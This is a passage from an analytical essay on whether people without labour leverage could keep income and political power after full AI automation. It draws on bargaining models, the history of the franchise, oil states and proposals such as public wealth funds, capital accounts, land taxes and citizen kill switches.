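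Data centre construction has still reached a record. North America's main markets had 7,481 megawatts of capacity under construction in the first half of 2026, almost 25 per cent more than a year earlier, according to Data Center Frontier's *CBRE*. Customers had already leased about 80 per cent of it. The $260 billion in cancelled projects were only plans, which companies might have carried out over many years or can still move elsewhere. Comparing that sum with the more than $800 billion that the largest technology companies expected to spend on AI and data centres in 2026 therefore exaggerates the effect of the cancellations.

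A town's leverage depends on how easily the developer can build elsewhere. If a data centre would cost $1 billion to build in the town and $1.05 billion in the next county, the developer should pay the town no more than $50 million for permission. The town could ask for much more if every other county refused too. Widespread opposition therefore matters more than any single victory. Data Center Watch found 843 opposition groups in 49 states, and its *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) described governments that had begun to restrict data centres before any company proposed one. However, other countries and towns that want the tax revenue may welcome the projects.

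Some communities have begun to set terms for developers. Voters in Perry, Ohio, approved a measure that makes developers of very large data centres provide financial guarantees if they want certain tax incentives. Voters in Grove City, Ohio, gave themselves a veto over large developments and set standards that developers must meet. These gains are small compared with a share of AI profits, but they show how communities can use the power to block a project to negotiate over it.

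This is good evidence against the claim that people have leverage only when production needs them, but weaker evidence about a world in which law no longer protects them. Local governments formally denied seven of the 16 projects in Relae's count and stopped another four with zoning bans. Those decisions protected residents because companies obeyed them, and residents could use elections to influence the officials who made them. Opponents are also delaying new data centres, but delays would matter less to owners who already had all the computing they needed.

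### Threats as a deterrent

People without legal means could threaten to damage property or infrastructure. Trammell and Patel imagine a worker who threatens to release a virus unless the rich hand over $100,000 a year. They do not propose to legalise this, but they think that "with some imagination" a society could give everyone enough destructive power to demand a say, though not enough to ruin the world. They compare this to going to the gym, which people have to do now that work no longer keeps them fit.

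The analogy leaves out most of the difficulty, which is making the threat credible. In the bargaining example, the population gets 10 because owners believe it will destroy 30 of their output. If owners refuse to pay and the population carries out the threat, the population loses 10 and gains nothing, so it has good reason to back down. If owners think there is only a 20 per cent chance that the population will carry it out, the threat is worth 2 instead of 10.

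Strikers lose wages while they are out, but they can return to work and strike again next year, so it may be worth bearing a loss now to make employers take the next strike seriously. A group that attacked a data centre might not get a second chance, so it may have less reason to accept a loss of its own.

Thomas Schelling, an economist who developed much of the theory of deterrence during the Cold War, argued that it is usually easier to deter someone from acting than to force them to act. People who live on their own farmland might credibly threaten to fight if capital owners tried to take it, because they would have little to lose. Their threat would be less credible if they were demanding a monthly income. Schelling also pointed out that a threat has to come with a promise not to carry it out if the other side complies. Thousands of separate groups could not collectively make that promise.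 Capital owners who paid one group would still have to worry about the rest, and would have shown that threats work.

Pressure is more useful when people can apply it in small amounts. The Hyundai union could strike for a few hours, see how the company responded and then stop for a whole day, and the factory was intact when everyone returned. A threat that can't be scaled down is hard to use in an ordinary dispute. Nobody would believe that a group meant to bring down a national power grid over a small cut in benefits. The poor would also suffer first in a blackout if owners had their own generators. Under the formula, an attack that harms the population as much as the owners provides no leverage.

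English farm labourers used limited destruction in 1830, breaking hundreds of threshing machines that had taken their winter work. Many farmers raised wages or gave up the machines, in some places for years. The government hanged 19 people and transported almost 500 to Australia. Farmers still needed the labourers for the harvest, so they had a reason to compromise that the owners of a fully automated farm would not have.

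Owners could also try to remove a threat instead of paying to avoid it. If guards, spare capacity and surveillance could eliminate the threat at a cost of 4, owners would keep 96, more than the 90 an agreement would leave them, so they would concede at most 4. The population's threat can therefore never win more than it would cost owners to protect themselves, and AI might make protection cheap. Preparing an attack could leave people worse off than posing no threat if it gave owners a reason to watch or imprison them.

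The most serious objection is that widespread means of destruction would endanger everyone, and no plausible gain in bargaining power could justify that risk. Some people would act out of anger or by mistake, whatever the owners had offered. If a million people could each cause a catastrophe alone, and each had an independent one-in-a-million chance of doing so in a given year, the chance of at least one catastrophe that year would be about 63 per cent.

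One person who stays home from work stops very little, so a strike becomes powerful only when many people agree that a grievance is serious enough to strike over. A safe replacement for strikes would also have to depend on many people agreeing. *The benevolence of the butcher* proposes giving everyone a piece of the key that controls AI, which would meet this requirement if thousands of people had to act together to block an order. But owners would have little reason to accept such a system once they no longer needed anyone's labour, so workers would have to win it while they could still strike.

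## Whether democracy survives when workers are not needed

Citizens of a democracy can influence their government by voting, without striking or threatening anyone. If elections still worked after full automation, a majority without capital could tax the machines' owners or restrict how they used the machines. The argument's fifth premise is that elections and law would not hold up once people lost the leverage that supports these institutions. Whether that is right depends partly on why the rich and powerful ever let everyone else vote.

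### Why elites conceded the vote

In the early nineteenth century, few people in Europe could vote, and those who could had good reason to expect that poorer people would tax them if given the vote. In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) argue that elites in Britain, France, Germany and Sweden extended the vote mainly because they feared revolution, and because nobody would have believed a promise of redistribution alone.

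In their theory, the elite prefers to keep power and pay no tax. The poor usually cannot change this, but a war or a slump occasionally gives them a real chance to revolt. The elite could offer them money, but everyone knows it will have no reason to keep paying once the crisis passes. Giving the poor the vote solves this problem, because they can then demand redistribution in quiet years too.

Suppose a poor household earns 30 a year, a revolution would leave it with 50 a year, and the highest workable tax on the rich would raise its income to 70. With the vote it would get 70 every year, so it would not revolt. If the elite kept power, it would pay the extra 40 only in years when revolt was possible. Let q be the chance of such a year, and suppose the household counts next year's income as worth 95 per cent of this year's. During a crisis, the elite's offer is worth as much as a steady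 income of:

30 + 40 × [1 − 0.95 × (1 − q)]

If q is 10 per cent, the offer is worth about 36, so the household revolts unless it gets the vote. If q is 80 per cent, the offer is worth about 62, and the elite can keep power by paying. The offer is enough to prevent a revolt only when q is above about 47 per cent.

Democracy, then, comes from a threat of revolution that is real but infrequent. Acemoglu and Robinson use this to explain why nineteenth-century Germany, which had Europe's largest socialist party, built a welfare state without becoming a democracy, while Britain and France extended the vote.

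If automation made revolt impossible, q would fall to zero. In this model, people without the vote would then get nothing, while those who already had it would be no worse off. Voters are safe only because Acemoglu and Robinson assume, for simplicity, that elites cannot take the vote back. *A Theory of Political Transitions* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2001) allows for coups. Redistribution then gives the rich a reason to overthrow democracy, and very unequal countries may alternate between democracy and dictatorship. However, the rich may have less to fear from voters than these models imply, since Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues find that democracy has no uniform effect on inequality.

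British history fits the theory fairly well. When the prime minister, Earl Grey, introduced reform in 1831, he told Parliament that he opposed universal suffrage and wanted "to prevent the necessity of revolution". Farm labourers had begun rioting against threshing machines only months before. Aidt and Franck compared English constituencies and found that those close to these riots later elected more reformers. Parliament widened the vote again in 1867, after a slump and riots in Hyde Park. But the first reform raised the electorate to only 813,000 and left 23 million people without a vote.

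In *Tearing at the Seams?*, von Knebel (2026) doubts that fear of revolt was the main cause of democracy, partly because countries with heavily armed citizens are not noticeably more democratic. This objection is not very strong, because gun ownership is a poor measure of how much a crowd can frighten a government. But the same literature review also describes another possible cause, which is that states came to need soldiers, taxes and educated workers. Most of Europe's universal suffrage laws came around major wars, when governments were asking ordinary people to fight and to pay for the fighting. If this explanation is right, automation threatens democracy more directly, because drones could replace conscripts while robots replace workers.

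### When revolt would pay

Acemoglu and Robinson, in *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy*, give a very simple condition for revolt. Let θ be the fraction of national income that goes to the rich, and μ the fraction of the economy that a revolution destroys. If the poor do nothing, they have 1 − θ between them. If they revolt, they take everything that survives, which is 1 − μ. They therefore gain if:

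θ > μ

This version assumes that every revolt succeeds. Suppose instead that a revolt succeeds with probability p, and that failed rebels lose their income but suffer no other punishment. Revolt then pays on average if:

p(1 − μ) > 1 − θ

Suppose a revolution would destroy 30 per cent of the economy. If the rich receive 40 per cent of income, the chance of success, p, has to exceed 0.6 divided by 0.7, or about 86 per cent. If they receive 90 per cent, p has to exceed only 0.1 divided by 0.7, or about 14 per cent. Extreme inequality can make a very risky revolt worthwhile, because people have so little income to lose.

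Governments can change this calculation by punishing failed rebels. If the punishment is as bad for the poor as losing a fraction c of national income, the condition becomes:

p(1 − μ) − (1 − p)c > 1 − θ

| Punishment for failure (c) | Chance of success needed if the rich receive 40% of income | Chance of success needed if the rich receive 90% of income |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86% | 14% |
| 0.5 | 92% | 50% |
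| 1 | 94% | 65% |
| 5 | 98% | 89% |

Rebels may lose their freedom or their lives, so c can easily be greater than 1. If the punishment is severe enough, people with almost nothing need nearly as good a chance of success as people who live well.

Automation could raise θ and lower p at the same time. Trammell and Patel expect capital's share of income to approach 100 per cent, which would give everyone else a strong motive to revolt if a few people owned the capital and nobody taxed it. But the same technology could supply the owners with guards. How far drones and surveillance would lower p is a military question, but even a moderate fall could be enough to deter a revolt. With θ at 90 per cent and no further punishment, revolt is worthwhile if p is 30 per cent but not if it is 10 per cent.

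The effect on μ is also uncertain. Rebels who captured a fully automated factory would not need its engineers to stay, so they might lose very little output. But if the owners could lock the machines remotely, μ would be close to 1, and revolt would not be worthwhile however likely it was to succeed.

The formula also gives the minimum owners would have to concede. If p and μ are both 30 per cent and there is no further punishment, people without capital can expect 21 per cent of national income from a revolt. Owners who leave them 10 per cent would have to offer another 11 percentage points to prevent one. If p were 10 per cent, owners would have to offer nothing. As in the theory of the franchise, they would have a reason to keep paying only while p stayed high.

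All of this assumes the poor act as one person. But each of them would benefit from a successful revolution whether or not they took part, so each would prefer to leave the danger to others. Acemoglu and Robinson describe how the Viet Minh, the communist movement that fought French rule in Vietnam, dealt with this by giving land to peasants who cooperated, even though its leaders favoured collective farms. But movements tend to fade quickly, and people who no longer met at work might find it harder to start one.

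### Which groups won democracy

In *Who Revolts?*, Dahlum, Knutsen and Wig (2019) recorded which social groups dominated mass movements against governments worldwide from 1900 to 2006. Movements of industrial workers were the most likely to lead to democracy, even after the researchers accounted for other explanations. The evidence on middle-class movements was mixed. Peasant movements rarely led to democratic reforms, according to the researchers' summary, *We checked 100 years of protests in 150 countries* (2019).

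Industrial workers had unions, allies in foreign labour movements and social democratic parties, and they could also stop production. It is hard to tell how much each of these helped them win democracy. If organisation mattered most, people without jobs might still win democracy by building strong associations of their own, but their prospects would be much worse if strikes mattered most. Peasants also did vital work yet had a poor record of winning democracy, which suggests that organisation mattered a good deal.

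A broad coalition might make up for some of the lost power to strike. *Joining forces*, which covers protest movements from 1900 to 2013, finds that socially diverse movements were more likely to overthrow authoritarian governments and establish democracy. Their size does not explain the difference. Full automation would put lawyers, drivers and engineers in the same position, which could give them a common cause.

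Peaceful movements also seem to do better at persuading rulers to reform. *Mass Mobilization and Incumbent-led Regime Changes* (Kiflemariam and Knutsen, 2026) links nonviolent movements to changes in which existing rulers make a country more democratic. Violent movements more often precede changes that do not make it more democratic, such as self-coups, in which a sitting leader seizes extra powers. But the rulers in all this research needed many people to work for them and carry out their orders, so it may be a poor guide to rulers who would not need them.

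### Whether democracy is temporary

The researcher Ben Garfinkel argued in 2021 that democracy may be a passing phase. States have existed for about 5,000 years, and nearly all of them were dictatorships until the past two centuries. Other trends have lasted two centuries and then reversed. Some ancient Greek states, for example, came close to democracy for about that long and then lost it.

Garfinkel also gives an economic argument, building on Acemoglu and Robinson. Industrialisation made democracy less frightening to elites, because voters cannot divide up a car factory as easily as an estate, and a factory owner can threaten to build the next one abroad. It also made refusing democracy more dangerous, because workers lived close together in cities and served in mass armies. Full automation would undo much of this, and a majority living on welfare payments might demand far more redistribution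 than workers ever did. Garfinkel sees the present as a period between industrialisation and automation when conditions happen to suit democracy.

He considered a future a thousand years from now in which people still exist and largely govern themselves. He first estimated an 80 per cent chance that a substantially smaller proportion of them would live in democracies, then lowered it to 65 per cent, partly because of readers' comments.

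The historical part of this argument is weak by itself, because how rare democracy looks depends on which societies one counts. Democracy is rare among all past and present states but common among industrial ones, and many hunter-gatherer bands seem to have made decisions by consensus. Some historical trends, such as the spread of Christianity and Islam, have also lasted well over a thousand years. The economic part is more worrying, and states that depend on oil revenue offer a partial test of it.

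### What oil does to democracy

Drago and Laine base their "intelligence curse" argument on the idea that AGI would be more like oil than a laptop. A laptop is useless without a worker, but an employer could buy AGI as a driver buys petrol, knowing exactly what it would do. Governments are still far from getting most of their revenue from taxes on AI companies. In 2022, corporate taxes supplied 11.5 per cent of government revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, and 6.5 per cent in the United States.

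Drago and Laine expect AI to be worse than oil in one respect, because it would not run out. Rulers of oil states worry that their wells will run dry or that customers will switch to other fuels, so they have some reason to develop other industries and educate the people who would work in them.

*Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), by the political scientist Michael Ross, is the classic study linking oil to weaker democracy. It compared the democracy scores of 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 with the size of their oil exports relative to their economies. Countries that relied more on oil exports were less democratic, even after Ross accounted for income, religion and how democratic each country had been five years earlier. The pattern also held outside the Middle East. Ross found some support for three explanations: oil governments could buy support with low taxes and generous spending,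 they could afford more soldiers and police, and fewer of their people moved into the kinds of jobs that had helped workers elsewhere to organise.

Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo dispute this in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). An oil-rich country may be undemocratic for reasons unrelated to oil. Saudi Arabia, for instance, was a monarchy before prospectors found oil there. Haber and Menaldo therefore used data on up to 168 countries between 1800 and 2006 to test whether each country became less democratic as it came to rely more on oil, gas and minerals. They also compared resource-rich countries with others in the same region. They found no general tendency towards dictatorship, and in some tests resources seemed to help democracy.

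Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that oil began to harm democracy only in the 1970s. Before then, foreign companies kept most of the profits from oil. Governments then took over the industry and collected the money themselves. In Haber and Menaldo's own data, oil made transitions to democracy less likely from that point on. This reply is fairly convincing, because oil could hardly free rulers from depending on their people while most of the profits were going abroad. But it mainly concerns dictatorships that stayed dictatorships. There is less evidence that oil brings down established democracies, though von Knebel cites research that oil-based economies are more likely to slide back into authoritarian rule.

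Norway is the most encouraging case. All its men could vote by 1898 and all its women by 1913, more than half a century before drillers struck oil at Ekofisk in 1969. The state has since saved much of its oil income in a public fund, worth about $2 trillion by 2025, and the country is still among the most democratic in the world. But the state has continued to need workers. Most adults have jobs, and their taxes pay for much of what the government does. So although Norway is good evidence that an established democracy can survive a large new source of income, it is only weak evidence that one can survive workers no longer being needed.

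Qatar and the United Arab Emirates come closer to not needing their citizens. Foreigners make up almost nine-tenths of the population and do most of the work, while many citizens have well-paid government jobs and generous benefits. Those citizens live comfortably but have little say in government. The foreign workers are essential but have even less say, because an employer can send any of them home and hire a replacement.

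### Institutions and norms

Democracy might outlast the conditions that produced it. Adam Przeworski and Fernando Limongi, in *Modernization* (1997), studied 135 countries between 1950 and 1990 and found that no democracy fell in a country with a higher income per person than Argentina's in 1975, about $6,000 in 1985 prices. Automation would presumably make countries much richer than that. Boix (2021), in *AI and the Economic and Informational Foundations of Democracy*, also thinks growth and capable governments may offset the strain AI puts on democracies.

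Von Knebel cites a more recent and less reassuring study by Boese and colleagues, which found that wealth helps prevent democracies from starting to decline but does not help once the decline has begun. Only about a fifth of democracies that had started to become autocratic avoided a breakdown. Apart from a few oil producers, every rich democracy has become rich through the work of its own voters, so nobody knows whether wealth would protect a democracy whose voters produced nothing.

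Institutions last only if those with real power keep obeying them. A court can order a president to leave office, but other people have to carry out the order. If machines did the work of police and soldiers, the order would matter only if those machines obeyed the court. Garfinkel points out that automated vote counting and law enforcement could protect democracy from tampering, but could protect a dictatorship just as well. Institutions can also survive in name only. The Roman Senate kept meeting for centuries after the emperors had taken its power.

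Another reply is that people respect each other's rights because they think it would be wrong not to. Swiss men voted by about two to one in 1971 to let women vote in federal elections, though there was no threat of revolution. Acemoglu and Robinson accept that changing values probably helped women in particular to win the vote. Retired people do not work or fight, yet rich countries spend about 8 per cent of national income on public pensions.

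These examples count heavily against the idea that every right depends on a threat. But Swiss men were voting on the rights of their wives and daughters, and today's workers expect to draw pensions themselves one day. Owners would have to respect the rights of people with whom they had much weaker ties. Almost everyone who could command the machines would have to follow this norm, because one person who ignored it might be enough to end democracy. The norm might be hardest to maintain a generation later, among heirs who had never needed anyone else's work.

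### Rivalry among owners

Capital owners would quarrel with each other. A chip company might want cheap land that belonged to someone else, and both might fear a government that could seize their property. Some political scientists think democracy came from conflicts like these, because newly rich people wanted protection from those who already held power. When they tested the idea on two datasets, they found democratisation was more likely where incomes were unequal but less likely where land ownership was unequal.

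It is unclear whether the owners of AI would behave more like industrialists or landlords. Albertus's *Landowners and Democracy* describes a broad consensus that large landowners are among the least likely to support democracy, partly because they cannot hide their land from the tax collector. Data centres and power stations are also hard to hide or move, though software is not. But Albertus also finds that landowners became friendlier to democracy in the late twentieth century, after dictators had shown they could take their land.

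But owners who wanted only protection from each other would not need popular support, because they could set up courts and a parliament among themselves. Eighteenth-century Britain had both, along with fierce competition between politicians, though very few people could vote. The majority would be in a much better position if it still had the vote when the owners began to quarrel. Each faction of owners would then have to compete for the majority's support, and none could safely abolish elections unless it trusted its rivals to share power afterwards.

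### The falling cost of sharing

Owners might share because it would cost them little. Giving $20,000 a year to each of about 340 million Americans would cost $6.8 trillion, more than a fifth of what the country now produces. If output grew a hundredfold and prices stayed the same, it would cost about 0.2 per cent of output. Owners who thought these payments would remove a 1 in 400 chance of losing everything would gain, on average, by making them. Garfinkel makes a similar point about redistribution in general. If people value extra wealth less as total wealth grows, elites would have less to lose from giving away half of it once it is enormous.

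This is probably the best reason to expect that most people would live decently even if they had no leverage. But people do not always give to others just because they can afford to. Paying $3 a day to each of the 800 million people who live on less than that would cost under $900 billion a year, which is less than 1 per cent of world output. Wars and bad governments would stop some of the money from arriving, but donors have not come close to sending that much. In 2024, the main donor countries gave about a third of 1 per cent of their national income in official aid for all purposes. The poorest people have hardly any leverage over voters in those countries, so this is an uncomfortable precedent for workers who lose theirs.

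Sharing would stay cheap only if the things people need stayed cheap. If rents rose in proportion to output, $20,000 would not pay for anyone's housing. Owners' willingness to share would also depend on what they want. Someone who wanted a comfortable life would not notice losing 0.2 per cent, but someone who wanted to settle as many planets as possible, or to stay ahead of a rival, might resent giving up any money at all.

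Even generous owners might not want to share power, because a majority that could vote itself 0.2 per cent of output could also vote itself half. Owners might be glad to pay everyone a comfortable allowance, as long as they set the amount.

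## Taxing capital and spreading its ownership

A majority that still had the vote could tax the owners of capital and use the money to buy shares, land or machines for everyone. People would then have capital of their own and would not have to depend on whatever allowance the owners chose. Trammell and Patel think this would in some ways be easier than redistribution is now. Governments currently let people keep much of what they earn so that they will work hard and start companies, and full automation would remove that reason. Voters also tend to think that people deserve inherited wealth less than wages.

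A scheme can give people income, ownership, or control over what the machines do without giving them the other two. A state pension provides only income. Someone with ordinary Anthropic shares owns part of the company but cannot outvote its founders. The US government has some control over US Steel without owning it, because it received a "golden share" with special rights in return for approving the company's sale to Nippon Steel (IANS, *US bill seeks 50 pc stake in AI companies*, 2026).

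### Ranking the schemes by control

Most proposals for sharing the gains from AI differ mainly in how much control they give citizens over capital, as Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, point out. They rank five possibilities, from least control to most:

| Scheme | Who owns the capital | What citizens can do | Nearest example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy | Existing owners | Hope that owners keep giving | Private charity |
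| Basic income | Existing owners | Vote for governments that tax and regulate the owners | No country pays everyone enough to live on |
| Public wealth fund | The state | Vote for governments that also act as shareholders | Alaska, Norway |
| Basic capital | Citizens | Collect dividends and vote as shareholders | US accounts for newborns |
| Basic capital with kill switches | Citizens | Redirect, shut down or destroy particular machines | None |

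Free public services, such as housing and food, could replace cash at any of these levels. The order is not strict, because a democratic fund that used its votes aggressively might give people more say than millions of small shareholders who never voted.

Alex Imas told Patel that he worries about a basic income because people who depended on it would be at the mercy of whoever was in power. Trammell and Ho think this may be too fatalistic. If one rich person evades tax today, the other rich taxpayers in effect pay for the courts and inspectors who pursue the evader. The rich could go on enforcing payments to everyone else in the same way. But this works only while they expect each other to keep enforcing the payments, so people might understandably want a firmer guarantee.

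People could use a basic income to buy shares themselves, but Trammell and Ho give three reasons why a government might buy shares for them instead. Many people might save too little, because they are used to living on wages. Spreading ownership may protect everyone, including those who would rather spend the money, by making it harder for a few owners to take over. A large fund can also make investments that are closed to small savers.

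### Public funds in Alaska and Norway

Alaska has put part of its oil income into a public fund since the 1970s and paid residents a yearly dividend since 1982. By 2025 the fund was worth over $80 billion, or more than $100,000 per resident, but that year's dividend was only $1,000. The state takes about 5 per cent of the fund's value each year and now spends most of that money on public services.

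The dividend has been less secure than the fund. Alaska's constitution protects the fund's principal, but politicians decide how to spend the earnings. In 2016, when oil revenue had collapsed, the governor vetoed about half the money for the dividend, which fell from around $2,050 to $1,022. The state's supreme court upheld the veto the next year. The dividend's popularity and Alaskans' right to vote did not prevent the cut when the budget fell short.

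Norway's sovereign wealth fund holds roughly $350,000 for each Norwegian. The government normally spends about 3 per cent of it a year through the ordinary budget, so Norwegians receive services instead of cheques. The fund invests only abroad and may not hold more than 10 per cent of the votes in any company. These rules make it a good way to share income from capital, but a poor model for a country that wants to control the machines on its own territory.

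### Capital accounts

A US law of July 2025 gives $1,000 to every American citizen born from 2025 to 2028. The money goes into a fund that tracks US shares, and the child generally cannot withdraw it before turning 18. At a 5 per cent return, it would grow to about $2,400 by then. Families may add up to $5,000 a year, and a child whose parents added the full amount every year could have roughly $140,000 at 18. The accounts make these children owners, but the fund's managers normally vote the shares.

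Much higher returns would make the accounts worth more but would not reduce inequality. About 3.6 million babies are born in the United States each year, so the government contributes about $3.6 billion a year, or about 0.002 per cent of American household wealth. If everyone earned the same return and reinvested it, that share would not change. Ending the division between owners and everyone else would require transferring thousands of times as much.

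Trammell and Patel suggest heavy taxes on large inheritances, with subsidies for small ones and perhaps a payment to every baby. They think such taxes would do less to discourage saving than other taxes on capital, because about half of what people leave to their heirs is money they did not live long enough to spend.

Ownership seems to survive a change of government better than a promise of payments. Britain opened accounts for children born from September 2002, usually with £250 from the state. A new government ended the scheme for children born after the start of 2011, but those who already had accounts kept them.

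Shares are easy to lose in other ways, however. In 1992 Russia began giving almost every citizen a voucher to exchange for shares in state companies. Inflation was destroying people's savings, and many sold their vouchers for very little. Within a few years, a small group of businessmen controlled much of the country's industry. A basic capital scheme would probably have to restrict sales, as Trammell and Ho mention, and stop people from borrowing against their shares. It would also have to choose the right shares. Patel asked what would happen if Anthropic became worthless and an unknown robotics company took over the economy, and Imas agreed that this was the main risk.

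### Proposals from companies and legislators

In April 2026, OpenAI proposed a public wealth fund that would give every citizen a stake in growth from AI. The same document proposed taxes on robots, and Altman called it a starting point (The Next Web, *OpenAI calls for robot taxes, a public wealth fund*, 2026). By July, OpenAI had reportedly discussed giving the US government 5 per cent of the company (Abdullahi, *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says*, 2026). If OpenAI were worth $1 trillion, that stake would be worth about $150 per American, and paying out 5 per cent of it each year would give each person around $7.

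According to the Windfall Trust's *Brief #14*, Anthropic proposed capital accounts and insurance against lost wages for now, and more generous unemployment benefits if unemployment reaches recession levels. It would add payments like a basic income, and new taxes to fund them, only if unemployment became unprecedented. People worried about workers' leverage would see this order as risky, because by the time unemployment is unprecedented, most workers will have lost their ability to strike and might find it harder to win such payments.

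The largest proposal is Senator Bernie Sanders's American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act of June 2026. AI companies with more than $200 million in annual sales would pay a one-time tax of 50 per cent, in shares. Companies with other businesses would first have to separate them from their AI business. Sanders's office estimates in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that the fund would be worth $7 trillion and could start by paying everyone in America more than $1,000 a year.

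That payment assumes an annual payout of 5 per cent. But the fund could not sell its shares, so the money would have to come from dividends. Sanders admitted that many AI firms make no profit, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026). If dividends came to 1 per cent of the shares' value, each person would get about $200. The fund might use its votes to demand higher dividends, though that would leave the companies with less to invest.

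Roll Call thought the bill unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. In late August, when it had still not become law, the Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) noted that companies or their shareholders might challenge such a law as unconstitutional.

President Trump prefers stakes that companies give voluntarily. He ordered plans for a US sovereign wealth fund in February 2025 and said in June 2026 that AI companies might give "pieces" of themselves to the public. The White House had published no details by July. Fortune (2026) reported that the government had already invested $27 billion in other companies, about $80 per American.

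### Capital flight

A country that taxes capital heavily may drive it abroad. Owners can keep their existing machines running and build all the new ones in other countries.

Suppose an investor has $100 million of equipment in each of two countries. One country raises its tax, and the investor then reinvests all profits in the other. At a 5 per cent return, the low-tax country would have twice as much of the equipment after about eight years, or after 14 years if the investor reinvests only the profits earned in the low-tax country. Trammell and Patel estimate around a decade. That gives a government time to notice and perhaps reverse the increase. At a 100 per cent return, which might be possible when robots build robots, the same shift would take between seven months and a year.

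This calculation assumes that equipment lasts, but Trammell and Patel cite a finding that AI chips lose 30 per cent of their value a year. If the investor spends all its replacement money in the low-tax country, along with a 5 per cent profit on the whole $200 million, its holding there rises to $140 million within a year, while its $100 million in the high-tax country falls to $70 million. So even at today's returns, the investor could have twice as much invested in data centres in the low-tax country as in the high-tax one within a year.

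Full automation would also remove one of the main things tying capital to a place, which is its need for skilled workers. A company cannot easily move a car factory away from the people who know how to run it, but a robot factory could go anywhere that had power and materials. Trammell and Patel add that some capital could operate in international waters or in space, outside any country's jurisdiction.

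Public ownership of shares partly solves this problem. A government that taxes a company's profits may lose the revenue when the company leaves, but a shareholder still receives dividends wherever the company goes. Public funds and capital accounts therefore have a practical advantage over a basic income paid from annual taxes. This advantage applies only to companies whose shares the public already holds, since a founder who feared another 50 per cent levy could start the next company abroad. Trammell suggested to Patel that a government could instead raise money with a broad tax, such as one on consumption, and buy shares at the market price. Investors would then have less reason to fear that the government would single out a successful company.

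Countries could also agree to tax capital at the same rate. In 2021, more than 130 of them agreed on a minimum tax of 15 per cent on the profits of large multinationals. But the United States objected, and in January 2026 the countries agreed to exempt American multinationals from the main rules. Many of the largest AI companies are American, so this is a discouraging precedent.

Small tax havens have been easier to pressure. In 2010 the United States threatened a 30 per cent tax on payments to foreign banks that hid American customers' accounts, and Switzerland gave up much of its banking secrecy. Switzerland's economy could not outgrow those of the countries that pressed it, because it needs workers and the country has only about nine million people.

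An automated economy would not have that limit. If a country with 10 per cent of the world's capital refused to tax it, while the rest of the world taxed away half of the return, the country's share would grow. With everything reinvested, it would own more than everyone else combined after about 91 years at an annual return of 5 per cent. At 100 per cent, this would take less than eight years, even if no foreign capital moved there. The country might then be strong enough to ignore sanctions, or to threaten the countries that imposed them. Trammell and Patel hope AI will make agreements easier to monitor and enforce, but call this hope tenuous.

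### Taxing land

Owners can't move land abroad, and taxing it does not reduce the amount that exists. A tax on natural resources therefore avoids both capital flight and the loss of new investment. But if the tax took more than the resources earn, nobody would want to own them. Natural resources earn only about 5 per cent of income, so a tax on them cannot raise much more than that.

In the United States, 5 per cent of national income would be roughly $4,500 per person a year. In an economy ten times as large, at the same prices, it would be $45,000. A land tax could therefore prevent poverty in a rich automated economy, although the owners of machines would keep the other 95 per cent and the power that comes with it. Renters would also lose part of the payment to rising rents.

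City land is worth much more than farmland because it is close to other people, so governments today could raise more than 5 per cent by including it in a land tax. Trammell and Patel expect this extra revenue to shrink if businesses no longer need to be near workers. Assessors would have to separate the value of a field from the value of its irrigation system, or the tax would discourage improvements.

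A land tax could force a family in a separate economy to give up its farm. That would be much less likely if the government shared the revenue equally. A family whose land was worth the average amount per person would get back as much as it paid.

### The cost in growth

Taxing capital discourages saving, and this would matter more after full automation than it does now. Growth in rich countries currently depends mostly on better technology, so lower saving makes them somewhat poorer without slowing growth permanently. If machines could build more machines without workers, growth would depend directly on how much of the machines' output people reinvested.

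Suppose capital earns 20 per cent a year and owners reinvest nine-tenths of what they receive. Capital then grows by 18 per cent a year, or about 143-fold in 30 years. If a tax takes a quarter of the return and the people who receive the revenue spend it all, growth falls to 13.5 per cent a year and capital grows 45-fold. If they reinvest half of the revenue, capital grows 86-fold.

The cost is large, but people without capital would still be far better off with the tax. They would receive a quarter of the income from capital instead of none, and that income would still grow 45-fold. The objection is more serious if a rival country does not tax its capital, because the country that does might fall behind militarily.

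Trammell and Patel mention a tax that would not discourage saving in a simple model of an automated economy. Everyone pays the same rate on what they spend, whenever they spend it, and the government divides the revenue equally. But owners who spent little and reinvested the rest would pay little tax and keep accumulating capital, so the tax would redistribute income without changing who has control.

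### When the state becomes the owner

A public fund large enough to control the machines would give a few people a great deal of power. Under Sanders's bill, a commission of seven people would vote half the shares of every large American AI company, whereas the founders and trustees who choose Anthropic's directors have no say over OpenAI or Google. The president would nominate the commission's members from a bipartisan list drawn up by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. Sanders wants the commission to block decisions that would harm the public, such as those that would destroy many jobs. The Washington Examiner's *Sanders AI plan would create seven-member commission with vast influence over economy* calls the commission's influence over AI and the wider economy "sweeping".

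A government that owned the machines would also have the army and the police. It would no longer need taxes from its citizens, so in Drago and Laine's terms it would have even less reason to invest in those citizens. Elections would have to restrain it, but a government that controlled all three might be able to ignore the results.

A smaller stake could still make a government a less careful regulator. A government that owns 2 per cent of a company worth $3 trillion has $60 billion at risk, so it has a financial reason to help the company grow, as Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) points out. Fortune also found that the government's existing stakes lack the kind of supervision Congress imposed on the 2008 bank rescue, which had a special inspector general, an oversight panel and regular audits. Even with that supervision, the inspector general complained that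 taxpayers were not learning what companies did with their money.

Trammell and Patel find state ownership somewhat attractive. If large investors earn higher returns, one national fund would be the most efficient investor, and AI managers could still compete with each other as private firms do. They conclude that the main reason to keep private property in an automated economy is to spread power. This is a good argument for capital accounts over a single fund, provided the accounts come with votes that people can easily combine.

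### A shared key to the machines

Votes and shares work only if the people who operate the machines respect them. The kill switches at the end of Trammell and Ho's ranking would give citizens direct control by letting them switch off capital, as strikers withdraw labour. *The benevolence of the butcher* similarly proposes giving everyone part of a cryptographic key, though no one could use their part alone.

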